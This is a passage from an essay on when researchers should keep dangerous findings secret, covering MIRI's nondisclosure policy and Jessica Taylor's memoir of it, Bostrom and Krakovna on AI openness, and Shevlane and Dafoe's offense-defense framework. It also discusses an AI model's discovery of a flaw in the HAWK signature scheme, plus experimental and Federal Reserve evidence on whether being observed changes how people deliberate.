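A group that hides its findings may still reveal them through its plans. In the discussion of Taylor's 2019 post on AI forecasts, a MIRI employee giving a personal view argued that "strategy implies details". For instance, an organisation that puts great effort into biosecurity reveals that it thinks biology is more dangerous than other sciences. The employee also cited the Soviet reaction to the Space Shuttle, and thought that if the Shuttle had really had a secret purpose, Soviet planners could probably have found it by asking what the Americans knew that they didn't.

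The history supports only part of this. According to The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)*, researchers at the Soviet Union's leading space institute calculated that the Shuttle would save no money and concluded it had a military goal. They guessed that the Americans wanted to test laser and particle-beam weapons in orbit and bring them back to Earth for adjustment. In February 1976 the Soviet leadership approved its own shuttle, Buran, partly to counter what it saw as American military use of space.

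Two mathematicians at another institute concluded instead that the Shuttle would drop a nuclear bomb on Moscow during its first orbit. They described the bombing run in detail, from the dive into the atmosphere to the return to California. But according to The Space Review's *Target Moscow*, they did not address the fact that the cargo doors were on top of the craft and could not open during re-entry. Many people later credited their report with causing the decision to build Buran, but it appeared after the government's decree. The historian Asif Siddiqi told The Space Review that officials could have used the report to strengthen commitment to that decision.

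Soviet analysts did notice that the official reason was false, and their government spent a great deal of money as a result. But two institutes inferred two different weapons from much the same evidence, and neither weapon existed. Much of the surviving evidence comes from memoirs, and the date of the laser theory is uncertain. Still, the episode suggests that rivals can infer from a suspicious strategy that there is something to look for, but not what it is. An observer who learned that the group was worried about a cheap way to cause a catastrophe might start searching, but would not learn from this to combine A and B.

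Another participant in the discussion suggested that forecasters who publish only the harmless part of their reasoning could also say roughly what share of their full reasoning depends on technical ideas they are withholding. Outsiders would then at least know how much they were missing.

Sometimes a researcher may want to hide even her reasons for secrecy. The MIRI employee imagined having five such reasons and being able to state only three. Listeners would think they had heard them all, so it might be more honest to say only that the balance of reasons favours privacy. The employee also gave the example of a student who hopes to work for a government and conceals an unpopular opinion. If she said she was concealing it, she would reveal that she had something to hide.

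A researcher sometimes cannot explain why she is keeping a dangerous idea secret, because explaining the danger would reveal the idea. One participant argued that it is unfair to treat her silence as dishonesty, because she would suffer for being right about the danger. She might also start to avoid any research that she could not defend in public.

A sceptic replied that it was absurd to refuse even an abstract explanation. The person withholding her reasoning could use historical or hypothetical cases, or tell someone both sides trust. If she refused to do any of these, the sceptic thought she should accept the damage to her reputation, since it was possible but very unlikely that she was right. This seems correct in most cases. The group in the example can say that two published techniques might be dangerous in combination without naming either. In a small enough field, though, even that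 description would let a competent reader identify the techniques.

### Secrecy between colleagues

MIRI had become secretive before it announced its policy. Jessica Taylor, who worked there from 2015 to 2017, described this in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021). (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, was a closely connected organisation that taught reasoning techniques.) She recalled that as leaders came to expect AGI sooner, many researchers moved to secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because answering might force someone to reveal that they had a secret project. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects.

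Taylor also wanted to write a blog post estimating when AI would arrive. People discouraged her, saying that a real conversation about the subject would bring AI sooner. She found it hard to object to such limits, because objecting meant talking about the institution that had set them.

Taylor had a psychotic episode in October 2017, and suggested that it was connected to an environment where people encouraged her to think that a blog post could destroy the world. Others disputed the connection, and Taylor mentioned that she had used psychedelic drugs. Her memoir cannot establish the cause, but in it she describes becoming more afraid of her own thoughts under secrecy, the opposite of what Soares reported from the closed retreats.

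Soares replied that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood some of their conversations. Another commenter defended the rules by comparing them with classified government work, where people often cannot discuss a project with their own teammates and may not be allowed to admit it exists. MIRI's rules seemed reasonable by that standard, if it really had information worth protecting.

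Taylor thought the rule against asking questions protected almost nothing, because it concealed only who was working on a secret project, and nobody could reconstruct an AI technique from that. MIRI could have let researchers say they had a secret project without saying which one. Since this would have served the stated purpose better, she suspected that the rule's real effect, and perhaps its motive, was to control people by isolating them.

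Taylor's inference about motive goes too far. A rule against asking is simple to follow, and one commenter had the impression that many researchers would rather stay quiet than work out exactly what they could say. Taylor answered that the rule was compulsory. But she was right about its drawbacks. MIRI had adopted secrecy partly so that ideas could move freely among colleagues, yet under this rule two researchers with related projects had to rely on an executive to notice the connection.

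People also disagreed about whether MIRI's public record entitled it to secrecy. One defender argued that Yudkowsky's published writing had shown his insight into alignment, and that donors had then given him something like academic tenure. They could pay him to work on ideas he could not share, as long as nobody simply trusted opinions or instructions of his that depended on hidden work. Another participant accepted this but stressed the condition, arguing that many accomplished AI researchers say they have important secrets, so an outsider should assume that any one researcher's secrets are almost certainly not enough to produce AGI. Earlier work could be evidence for a secret only if it was impressive in the same way the secret was supposed to be.

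On that test, MIRI's record supports less than its defenders wanted. Its published mathematics was good evidence that its staff could do original work, but much weaker evidence that they had found a workable alternative to gradient descent.

### What became of the policy

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research effort MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Most ambitious research fails, and this effort might also have failed in public. But outsiders know little about what MIRI tried, so they cannot easily avoid repeating it or judge whether criticism would have exposed the problem sooner. When MIRI announced its policy of withholding research by default, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that it would at least generate data about the consequences of such a step, but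 it has generated very little that anyone outside MIRI can use.

The policy also never got a real test of whether it prevented harm. Soares had feared that a successful theory of alignment would speed up AI, but MIRI did not produce one. Meanwhile, companies used gradient descent to build much more powerful systems, and the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 surprised some of MIRI's staff. Soares had said that secrecy would matter less in a situation close to this one.

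In early 2024 MIRI announced that it would probably put policy and public communication ahead of research. It now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. To persuade them it had to explain its reasoning, and it described candour as a good default. It also planned to communicate better about its research. MIRI published an internal poll from autumn 2023, in which its researchers' median forecast was nine years until AGI. In 2017, Taylor had met resistance when she wanted to publish a similar forecast.

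By 2025 one MIRI employee, speaking personally, counted two clear successes for MIRI: the mathematical research programme it had begun publishing before the policy, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public by Yudkowsky and Soares. The employee said an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The comparison is a little unfair to secret work, which cannot influence other researchers while it stays secret.

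The employee was answering a critic who believed that MIRI had withheld most of its work for fear of information hazards. The critic wanted a list of its safe projects with their costs and, for the dangerous ones, at least the hours spent, the general type of project and whether it was still going. The employee replied that people somewhat overestimated how much MIRI had withheld for safety. That fear had led MIRI to keep research closed by default, but the employee said it withheld full lists of its work and spending because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one in detail. Donors may reasonably accept that arrangement, but the danger of MIRI's ideas doesn't justify it.

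## The case for deciding finding by finding

Supporters of selective disclosure want each release to help defenders more than attackers, so they would decide case by case rather than default to openness or secrecy. Some of the information a laboratory holds is much more dangerous to publish than the rest. The laboratory might publish one result in full and share another only with the manufacturer of a vulnerable product.

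Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, argues that complete secrecy and complete openness about AI would both be very bad, and that nobody has to choose between them. She separates technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards. A developer could even divide a single program, publishing the code that specifies an AI system's goal and withholding the code that makes the system good at achieving it. The public could then check the goal without being able to run the system. Santana, in *The Value of Openness in Open Science*, argues similarly about science in general that practices meant to increase transparency can backfire, and that scientists should balance openness against their other values.

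### Which kinds of openness help

Nick Bostrom considered each kind of openness separately in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He focused mainly on two long-term problems: how to make very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and how to ensure that whoever controls it uses it for the common good.

Bostrom had the most doubts about openness in science and source code. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ only in their data and computing power, so more of them will be close to the lead. If a finished system needs six more months of work to make it safe, a developer two years ahead can do that work and stay ahead, but one who is a month ahead would lose the lead to someone less careful. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower. On the other hand, openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the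 benefits of AI for itself. Bostrom thought this kind of openness probably made an existential catastrophe more likely on balance. But he noted that someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to favour it, since it might bring those people the benefits of advanced AI before they die.

The danger also depends on timing. If advanced AI is far off, today's results will have spread widely before the final stage, so a laboratory could publish now and stop later. But if everyone knows that it can stop, its openness now doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom pointed out that a laboratory may also find it easier to open up later than to close.

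He considered data similar to code, with the added problem of users' privacy. But many data sets are useful for only one application, and publishing them does little to advance the technology.

By contrast, openness about safety techniques seemed "unambiguously good" to Bostrom, as long as it did not reveal too much about other things. Developers get less objective feedback on whether a system is safe than on whether it works, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety, and safety research gains more from outside critics. Outsiders also have less to gain from making a company's product more powerful, so they may put more of their effort into safety. Bostrom allowed that a group of exceptionally careful altruists might do better without outsiders, but added that most groups will think this describes them.

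Openness about capabilities helps governments and the public prepare, and lets a government see when it would have to step in to keep control. But it may also intensify competition, as it does in one simple model of an AI race that Bostrom cites. Bostrom was more positive about openness on goals, values and governance, because it favours projects whose aims many people share. Rivals who expect to benefit from a project's success also have less reason to neglect safety to beat it.

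These verdicts are most useful for information that contains no technical ideas, such as a laboratory's goals or its rules for handling accidents. They are less useful for the research that worried MIRI, because Bostrom's approval of openness about safety techniques doesn't extend to techniques that also help people build more capable AI.

AI has also made some technical distinctions less reliable as guides to what is safe to share. In 2016 Krakovna thought it safer to share papers than code, because results were hard to reproduce from a paper alone. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes how a cryptographer working with AI models in the summer of 2026 turned much of a difficult mathematical paper into working code in two days. A neural network that costs millions to train is harder to reproduce. But a laboratory that publishes a paper and withholds the code should now expect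 others to be able to reproduce the work sooner.

### What attackers and defenders would gain

Two safety techniques can differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker, so a researcher with a particular finding needs more specific questions than Bostrom's. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) provide some in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, but they consider only whether publication would increase or reduce the harm from deliberate misuse. They do not weigh the general benefits of science, so a finding could fail their test and still be worth publishing.

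Publication helps attackers less if they already have the knowledge or would get it anyway. Some attackers could make the discovery themselves and might then share it with others. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the common argument among researchers that another group will soon publish the same result. If every laboratory accepted that argument, they would all publish and each could blame the others. A researcher should instead ask what decision she would want the whole field to make.

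For a paper to help attackers, they must also be able to use it. It may contain everything they need, or it may be useless without a large investment and more expertise. Knowledge of defenses can help attackers too, since someone who knows how a detection system works may be able to evade it.

The attackers who benefit most from a publication are therefore skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, publishing it helps almost every attacker able to use it. Publishing code helps less skilled people, and publishing a trained model helps those who cannot afford to train one. If the group in the example published its idea of combining A and B, it would mainly help people who could follow the existing protocols but had not thought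 of the combination.

The same questions apply to defenders. If they already know about a danger, or would soon discover it, a public warning adds little. If the danger is one of many hidden weaknesses, it may tell them exactly where to look. Three further things determine how much they can do with the warning:

- how many additional people will work on a solution
- whether a good solution exists, which is less likely if the weakness is fundamental to the system or the attack is hard to detect
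- how easily the solution can spread, which depends on whether one organisation can impose it or millions of people must act

### Why software is a special case

When OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, it called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker before telling the public. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version of GPT-2, partly to show that attackers could easily do the same. One of them objected that OpenAI had waited several months, while the delay for a software flaw is often about one month.

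Shevlane and Dafoe think disclosure works well for software because of features that many other fields lack. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically over the internet. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw themselves, because finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery.

Other fields have no equivalent of the software patch. Scientists have no vaccine for some viruses, including HIV, so a paper that helps someone make a dangerous virus may do little to help anyone prevent an outbreak. Airports and oil facilities had no cheap, effective defence against drones when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote. A centrifuge design helps a country make a bomb without helping its neighbour build a better shelter.

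Their most telling example is a computer security researcher who in 2003 published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. By his own account, the only simple and completely effective remedy was to give up master keys. Owners would have had to change the locks one building at a time. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although publishing such findings was normal in his field.

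Misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which can be even harder to change than locks. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit nobody can patch. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but someone would have to monitor calls, pay for the computing and deal with false alarms. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector. Large technology companies would have to provide many of the defences, but publication may teach them little because they employ enough AI researchers to make many of the discoveries themselves.

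Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They were judging the whole field in 2020, and they relied on examples rather than measurements. Their questions are more useful now than their conclusion, because a researcher can apply them to whatever attackers and defenders can currently do.

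### A rough calculation

A simple formula shows how some of these considerations combine. Let T be the number of years until others find the result. Let a be the yearly chance of catastrophe that publication adds by helping attackers, and d the yearly chance that it removes by improving defence. If others publish the result when they find it, publishing now makes a difference only for the next T years. It therefore adds about this much to the total chance of catastrophe:

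T × (a − d)

The approximation is good when the yearly chances are small. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| T | a | d | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.5% | 0.2% | +1.2 percentage points |
| 6 months | 0.5% | 0.2% | +0.15 percentage points |
| 4 years | 0.5% | 0.7% | −0.8 percentage points |
| 6 months | 0.5% | 0.7% | −0.1 percentage points |

Publication raises the risk when a exceeds d and lowers it when d exceeds a, while T affects only the size of the change. If others will find the result soon, that is a reason to think the decision matters less, but not a reason to think that publishing makes people safer. The smaller danger may still be large. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, raising its probability by 0.15 percentage points adds 150,000 expected deaths.

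The formula leaves out the ordinary benefits of publication, including the chance that a reader finds a mistake in the result. It also treats a and d as constant, though attackers can often use a finding before defenders have a fix. Suppose that publication adds 0.5 percentage points of risk every year, while defence removes nothing in the first year and 0.7 points in each later year. If T is two years, publication adds 0.3 points overall. If T is four years, it removes 0.1, because the later reductions have had time to make up for the first year. When a and d vary like this, whether publication does harm or good can depend on T.

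The formula also assumes that whoever finds the result next will publish it. If an attacker finds it and says nothing, withholding leaves defenders ignorant of a method the attacker already has. T also depends partly on what other researchers decide. If they all withhold the result, it could stay unpublished long after the next group discovers it.

Finally, a researcher can choose among several forms of disclosure, each with its own a and d. The group might estimate that publishing the combination of A and B would add 0.5% a year and remove 0.2%. Telling only the few people able to build a defence might keep most of the 0.2% benefit while adding very little danger. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest comparing such options before deciding, and working harder on defensive tools that a researcher could release instead of the dangerous result. A laboratory could also use tiered access, giving more sensitive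 material only to readers who pass stricter checks.

### HAWK

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed a flaw in HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes now in use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering HAWK as a standard, and it had survived two years of expert review.

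Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found the flaw in the HAWK signature scheme in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The researcher who worked with it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. To forge HAWK signatures, an attacker must solve a puzzle about a grid of points in many dimensions. The model found a symmetry in the grid that roughly halves the number of dimensions the attacker must handle. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, estimate that the attack reduces the work needed to break HAWK-512 from 2^150 operations to 2^108, which is about four trillion times fewer but still impractical.

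Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its findings in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published the mathematics, along with code that breaks a small version of HAWK the designers had provided as a challenge. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, explaining that simple fixes, such as doubling the parameters, would make it uncompetitive (The Hacker News, 2026). NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists HAWK as withdrawn.

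Shevlane and Dafoe's questions make this an easy case for publication. Nobody was using HAWK, so attackers had nothing to attack and *a* was close to zero. Withdrawal was a complete fix, and it was easy to spread because nobody had to replace anything. Anthropic could therefore safely publish all its reasoning, even if others would have taken years to find the flaw.

They would probably have found it much sooner. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026), submitted to the cryptography preprint archive on 30 July, describes another attack, derived by a different route. For HAWK-512, the best earlier analysis required solving the puzzle in 513 dimensions. Mureau and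 Pellet-Mary reduced this to 385, and Anthropic's attack reduced it to 257. A human team had thus made about half as much progress by the same week. This single case doesn't show how long secrets usually last.

Publication also helped expose a mistake in another attack on the same scheme. On 25 June, four researchers published an argument that an attacker could break HAWK far more efficiently than anyone had thought if some unproved assumptions held. They said they had not yet tested these assumptions. Saarinen tried to implement the attack with the help of AI. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a very small version of HAWK and in none of 51 on a version twice the size. He traced the problem to one of the assumptions and published a rebuttal ten days after the paper appeared. He could find the error because the researchers had published their reasons and doubts along with their conclusion.

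The decision would have been much harder if banks and phone makers had already adopted HAWK. They would have had to replace it in every device, which might have taken years, and attackers could have studied the published method in the meantime. The month or so between Anthropic's warning to the designers and publication would probably have been far too short. Anthropic asked what researchers should do if an AI model finds a flaw with immediate real-world effects, but did not answer the question. It said an answer would need input from universities, governments and industry.

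### Interested judges and little evidence

The main objection to selective disclosure is that people with a stake in these decisions will make them with very little evidence. Academics want credit for their discoveries, so they have a reason to underestimate a. A company that sells products based on a finding has a reason to overestimate a. Nobody knows the true values, and small errors can matter a great deal. In the first row of the table, publication added 1.2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If the estimates of a and d could each be wrong by a factor of three, the real effect could be anything from a reduction of 1.7 points to an increase of 5.7. A researcher could therefore use reasonable estimates to justify either publishing or withholding the finding.

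A fixed default leaves laboratories less discretion than deciding finding by finding. Outsiders can also see more easily whether a laboratory has broken a rule to publish everything than whether it has estimated a finding's danger honestly. If several groups have the same finding and decide separately, the one that most underrates the danger is the most likely to publish, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

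Judging papers one at a time can also miss where a line of research is heading. Some people thought GPT-2 would be of little use for disinformation because its users could hardly control what it wrote. Other researchers soon began to solve that problem. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging the family of methods a paper is likely to lead to. This is sensible but makes the estimate even more speculative. Soares thought MIRI could not make such predictions at all.

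Supporters of selective disclosure can reply that a default still requires judgement. Whoever chooses it must guess how a compares with d for every future finding before seeing any of them, and may be just as biased as someone judging each finding. MIRI's default also allowed exceptions, so someone still had to decide which results to release.

They can also reply that many cases don't require precise numbers. Anthropic did not have to estimate a yearly chance of catastrophe to know that nobody was using HAWK. Someone who designs a better uranium centrifuge can see that it does not help anyone survive a nuclear attack. A field could turn these clear cases into rules and leave only the uncertain ones to judgement. Krakovna proposed something similar in 2016, urging the leading AI companies to write joint guidelines on what to share. If the companies agreed on the guidelines before making a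 discovery, they would have less opportunity to shape the rules around it.

The reply works well for findings at either extreme, but it is harder to apply for the group that discovered how to combine A and B. Its members know a lot about the attack and perhaps very little about possible defences, so their estimate of d is mostly a guess. They could improve it by privately asking people who would have to build the defences, much as Anthropic consulted HAWK's designers before publishing. Each person they ask could leak the idea, but if they ask nobody, they are treating their own ignorance of defences as evidence that none exists.

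## Whether people reason better in private

A group that withholds its reasons, or shares them only with the few people who could build a defence, does most of its thinking unobserved. MIRI's researchers believed that their closed retreats helped them think. If privacy helps people in general think, a rule that researchers must publish every doubt could make the reasoning they publish worse. But people may prepare better when they know that others can observe them. Economists call this the discipline effect, and it competes with the conformity effect, in which observed people dissent less and hide their doubts.

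### Whether a fair judge does any harm

In 2019 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended privacy in a debate about whether blackmail should stay illegal. He argued that people need somewhere to experiment, worry and learn without others judging them. Otherwise, he said, they choose what to do, and even what to think, according to how it will look.

Jessica Taylor, the critic of secret AI forecasts, replied that much of this assumed unfair judges. If people punish one another for the wrong things, more information will make matters worse. But a fair judge never does worse with more information, because she can ignore whatever doesn't help her. Taylor was not calling for an end to privacy, and said she was uncertain about it.

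Raymond Arnold, who helped run the discussion site LessWrong, believed that even fair and favourable judgements distort thinking. Suppose a possible employer overhears him thinking aloud. Whether the employer correctly concludes that he is clever or that he isn't, Arnold now has a reason to think in ways that look good. He could work on an obviously sensible idea, or on a strange one that is probably stupid but might turn out to be useful. A well-meaning audience will find it easier to reward the sensible idea. Arnold thought rewards distort thinking less than punishments do, but in the same way.

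Taylor answered that a judge who could see why he chose the strange idea could reward him for taking a good gamble. If that was too complicated, she could ignore his thoughts. Arnold replied that real judges have limited time and ability, and that weighing every thought fairly would take a lot of both. He pointed out that he and Taylor had already spent some time on this question without agreeing.

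### Two games in which information hurts

Other participants mentioned two results from game theory that weaken Taylor's principle even for judges with unlimited ability.

Signalling means doing something difficult or expensive to show others what you are like. Suppose that 90% of researchers are able and do work worth 100 to an employer, while the other 10% do work worth 50. The employer can't tell them apart, so it pays everyone the average, 95. Then suppose the employer can read researchers' notebooks, and researchers can spend months making these look impressive. For an able researcher, the effort is as bad as losing 20 in pay, and for a less able one, it is as bad as losing 60. If only able researchers make the effort, the employer will pay 100 for an impressive notebook and 50 for an ordinary one.

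| | Pay if notebooks are private | Pay minus effort if notebooks are open |
|---|---|---|
| Able researcher | 95 | 100 − 20 = 80 |
| Less able researcher | 95 | 50 |

Able researchers make the effort because 80 is better than 50. The others don't, because they would end up with 100 − 60 = 40 instead of 50. The employer now judges everyone correctly and pays them what their work is worth, yet every researcher is worse off. The game has another stable outcome, in which nobody bothers with the notebooks and everyone still earns 95.

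The second result comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both know they will play exactly ten rounds, both will defect in the tenth, because there is no later round in which they could be punished. Cooperating in the ninth round can't earn them anything in the tenth, so they defect in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

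If the players don't know which round is the last, they can score higher. Let *p* be the chance that another round follows, and suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Cooperating earns an expected 3/(1 − *p*) points, while defecting now earns 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*), so cooperating is at least as good whenever *p* is at least one half. Telling the players when the game will end can therefore cut their scores from 3 points a round to 1.

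Taylor's principle is correct for a judge who decides alone about people whose behaviour is fixed, but in these games people change their behaviour because of what others can find out. The employer could solve the notebook problem by promising to ignore the notebooks, as Taylor suggested, but only if researchers believed the promise. If the employer arranges things so that it can't read the notebooks, it doesn't need to promise anything.

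The participant who raised the signalling result didn't know of any research on whether privacy prevents such waste in practice. There is some evidence on a related question, how being observed affects a group's decisions.

### Judgement that nobody can write down

The AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit also objects to publishing all reasoning, but on the grounds that much of it can't be put into words. His example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One part searches through possible moves, and anyone can read the sequences it considers. Another part, a neural network, rates how promising a position is. The rating depends on experience of a huge number of games, and nobody can explain it by pointing to a few of them. Kulveit thinks human experts also combine steps they can describe with trained intuitions they can't.

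If others insist on an explanation, an expert may invent one. Kulveit imagines someone who feels that a colleague would not benefit from a system for organising tasks. Pressed for reasons, he cites some studies he saw on Twitter, and he drops his view when the other person points out that the studies are weak. But his view had come from meeting about a hundred similar people, so he has abandoned a view based on good evidence because he gave a bad argument for it. Kulveit also suspects that a Go master who played only the moves he could best justify would play much worse.

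Therefore, no one can completely satisfy the full transparency norm. The dissenting member of the group in the example might sense that combining A and B would fail without being able to say why. The group can still publish evidence of how reliable his intuition is, such as how many similar combinations he has tried and how often his predictions were right. Kulveit recommends roughly this and thinks society would benefit from somewhat more transparent reasoning overall. A track record is also safer to publish than a technical explanation.

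Intuition can be wrong, and someone who declines to explain himself may just have a prejudice. Readers have more reason to trust a Go master's intuition than a forecaster's intuition about AGI, because the Go master has played thousands of games and seen who won each one.

### Guessing the colour of a jar

Fehrler and Hughes (2015), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, directly tested the effect of being observed by having 132 students in Zurich play a game in groups of three. In each group, two committee members had to decide whether a jar was red or blue, and an observer judged how well informed each member was.

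A computer chose the jar at random. Each member had a 25% chance of being well informed, which meant receiving a ball of the jar's true colour. Otherwise he received a ball drawn from the jar, in which 11 of the 20 balls were the true colour, so it was right only 55% of the time. The members told each other the colour of their balls, lied or said nothing, then chatted for about 90 seconds and voted. The group chose red only if both voted for it.

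The observer then learned the jar's true colour and estimated the probability that each member was well informed. Members' earnings depended only on this estimate, so they wanted to look well informed. The observer earned up to 100 points for an accurate estimate and at most 3 for a correct group decision. Much like Taylor's just judge, she had hardly any reason to do anything but assess people accurately.

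Fehrler and Hughes compared three levels of transparency. Under secrecy, the observer saw only the group's decision. Under "mild transparency" she also saw how each member voted, and under full transparency she could read the whole discussion too.

Their model predicts that secrecy makes members honest. The observer can't tell the two members apart, so both want the group to be right. They share what they know and follow whoever is better informed. They go wrong only if both are poorly informed, which happens 56% of the time (0.75²), and they then guess wrong, which happens in 45% of those cases. The predicted error rate is therefore about 25%.

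Under full transparency, a poorly informed member with a blue ball may suspect that his partner, who has a red one, knows better. But a well-informed member never needs to change his mind, so a poorly informed member who switches to red reveals that he is poorly informed. He also gains nothing by admitting it, and since everyone claims to be well informed, the claim is uninformative. In the model, each member therefore votes for the colour of his own ball. If the jar is red, each votes correctly with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.55 = 66%, and both do so only 44% of the time, so the predicted error rate for red jars is 56%.

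The students made fewer mistakes with red jars than the model predicted, but still far more than under secrecy:

| What the observer saw | Errors, blue jar | Errors, red jar | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group decision only | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Decision and individual votes | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| Decision, votes and discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

Watched groups did better with blue jars because being watched made it harder for them to agree on any other decision, and disagreement automatically produced a decision for blue.

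The cleanest comparison involves groups in which a well-informed member had a red ball and a poorly informed one had a blue ball. Under secrecy, these groups never made a mistake. Under full transparency, they were wrong 45% of the time, although one member knew the answer and could say so, because about half of all claims to be well informed were lies, compared with fewer than 1% under secrecy. In a sample of chats that Fehrler and Hughes published, one watched voter complained that they couldn't both always be well informed, and the other replied, "You can really give up on the chat." In another chat, an unwatched member admitted that he was poorly informed and accepted his partner's colour.

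Under mild transparency, when the observer could see votes but not the discussion, well-informed members unexpectedly lied about the colour of their ball 19% of the time. Lying made their partner more likely to vote wrongly, which made the well-informed member easier to identify. A research group that keeps its discussions private but publishes each member's final position might give members a similar motive to mislead each other. Publishing a joint conclusion without names would avoid this.

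The paper's title claims more than its results support. Given the standard errors, the overall difference between 27% and 33% could easily be due to chance, though the differences for each colour are not. Observers also recognised ability better under full transparency. On average they gave well-informed members a 61% chance of being well informed and poorly informed members 29%, compared with 54% and 37% under secrecy. A public deciding whom to trust on a dangerous technology would value that. The members also earned nothing for a correct decision, whereas researchers who fear a catastrophe presumably care whether they are right.

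### The Federal Reserve after October 1993

A change at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, shows what happened when experts with more at stake lost their privacy. The bank's Federal Open Market Committee sets the main US interest rate. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones.

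Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had argued against publication. He told a congressional committee that members needed to test half-formed ideas, and that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

The transcripts show how much disagreement the official votes concealed. *The FOMC* (Meade, 2005), an article based on them, puts official dissent under Greenspan at 7.5% and disagreement about interest rates inside the meetings at around 30%. It cites a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where judges dissented in 40% of private conference votes but only 9% of official decisions. People who read only the votes would have thought these experts much surer than they were. The gap supports Taylor's complaint about secrecy, but it also suggests that members voiced their doubts because they thought nobody outside would hear them.

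*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) compared the meetings before and after the change and found that members became less willing to disagree. An earlier version (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) reported this effect for both the current interest rate and the likely direction of future policy.

In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2017), Hansen, McMahon and Prat also looked for the discipline effect. They used software to sort the words of the transcripts into topics, and compared the four years before the change with the four years after it. In the discussion of interest rates after the change, the average member made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions, but spoke 30% more words and used 45% more numbers. Members seem to have replaced debate with prepared speeches.

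The economy and many other things also changed in those years, so Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Transparency should affect newer members more because they have more of their reputation still to make. The estimates below compare a newcomer with a colleague who had 20 more years of experience, as a percentage of the average before the change.

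| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | no clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | no clear change | −52% |
| Range of topics | wider | narrower |

Newcomers brought more data to the first discussion, which members prepared for over several weeks. In the second, which Greenspan began by stating his preferred policy, newcomers took part less and stayed closer to what others said. Newcomers also became slightly less likely to use language associated with dissent. Hansen and colleagues interpret the first pattern as discipline and the second as conformity.

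Hansen and colleagues compared the two effects by measuring whether colleagues later discussed the topics a member had raised. After the change, newcomers became more influential by this measure, including with Greenspan. They conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity.

This conclusion depends on treating influence as a sign of useful information, but colleagues may take up a topic because it is safe to discuss in public, and a member can add numbers to a speech to look diligent. The evidence for discipline also has a weakness. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis for October 1990, when nothing had changed, they found a rise in newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion about as large as the one they attribute to transparency. That rise was not statistically significant, so it may be noise. The evidence for conformity is imperfect too. When they applied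 their method to Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent, the result pointed the same way but was not significant.

### Fewer objections and better decisions

Dissent can fall without decisions getting worse. In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) analysed 5,570 recommendations that committee members made at 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. They too found that members disagreed with the chairman less after the change. But they estimate that members were more likely to recommend the right policy under transparency, if mistakes in booms and recessions count as equally bad. Members did better under secrecy in booms and under transparency in recessions.

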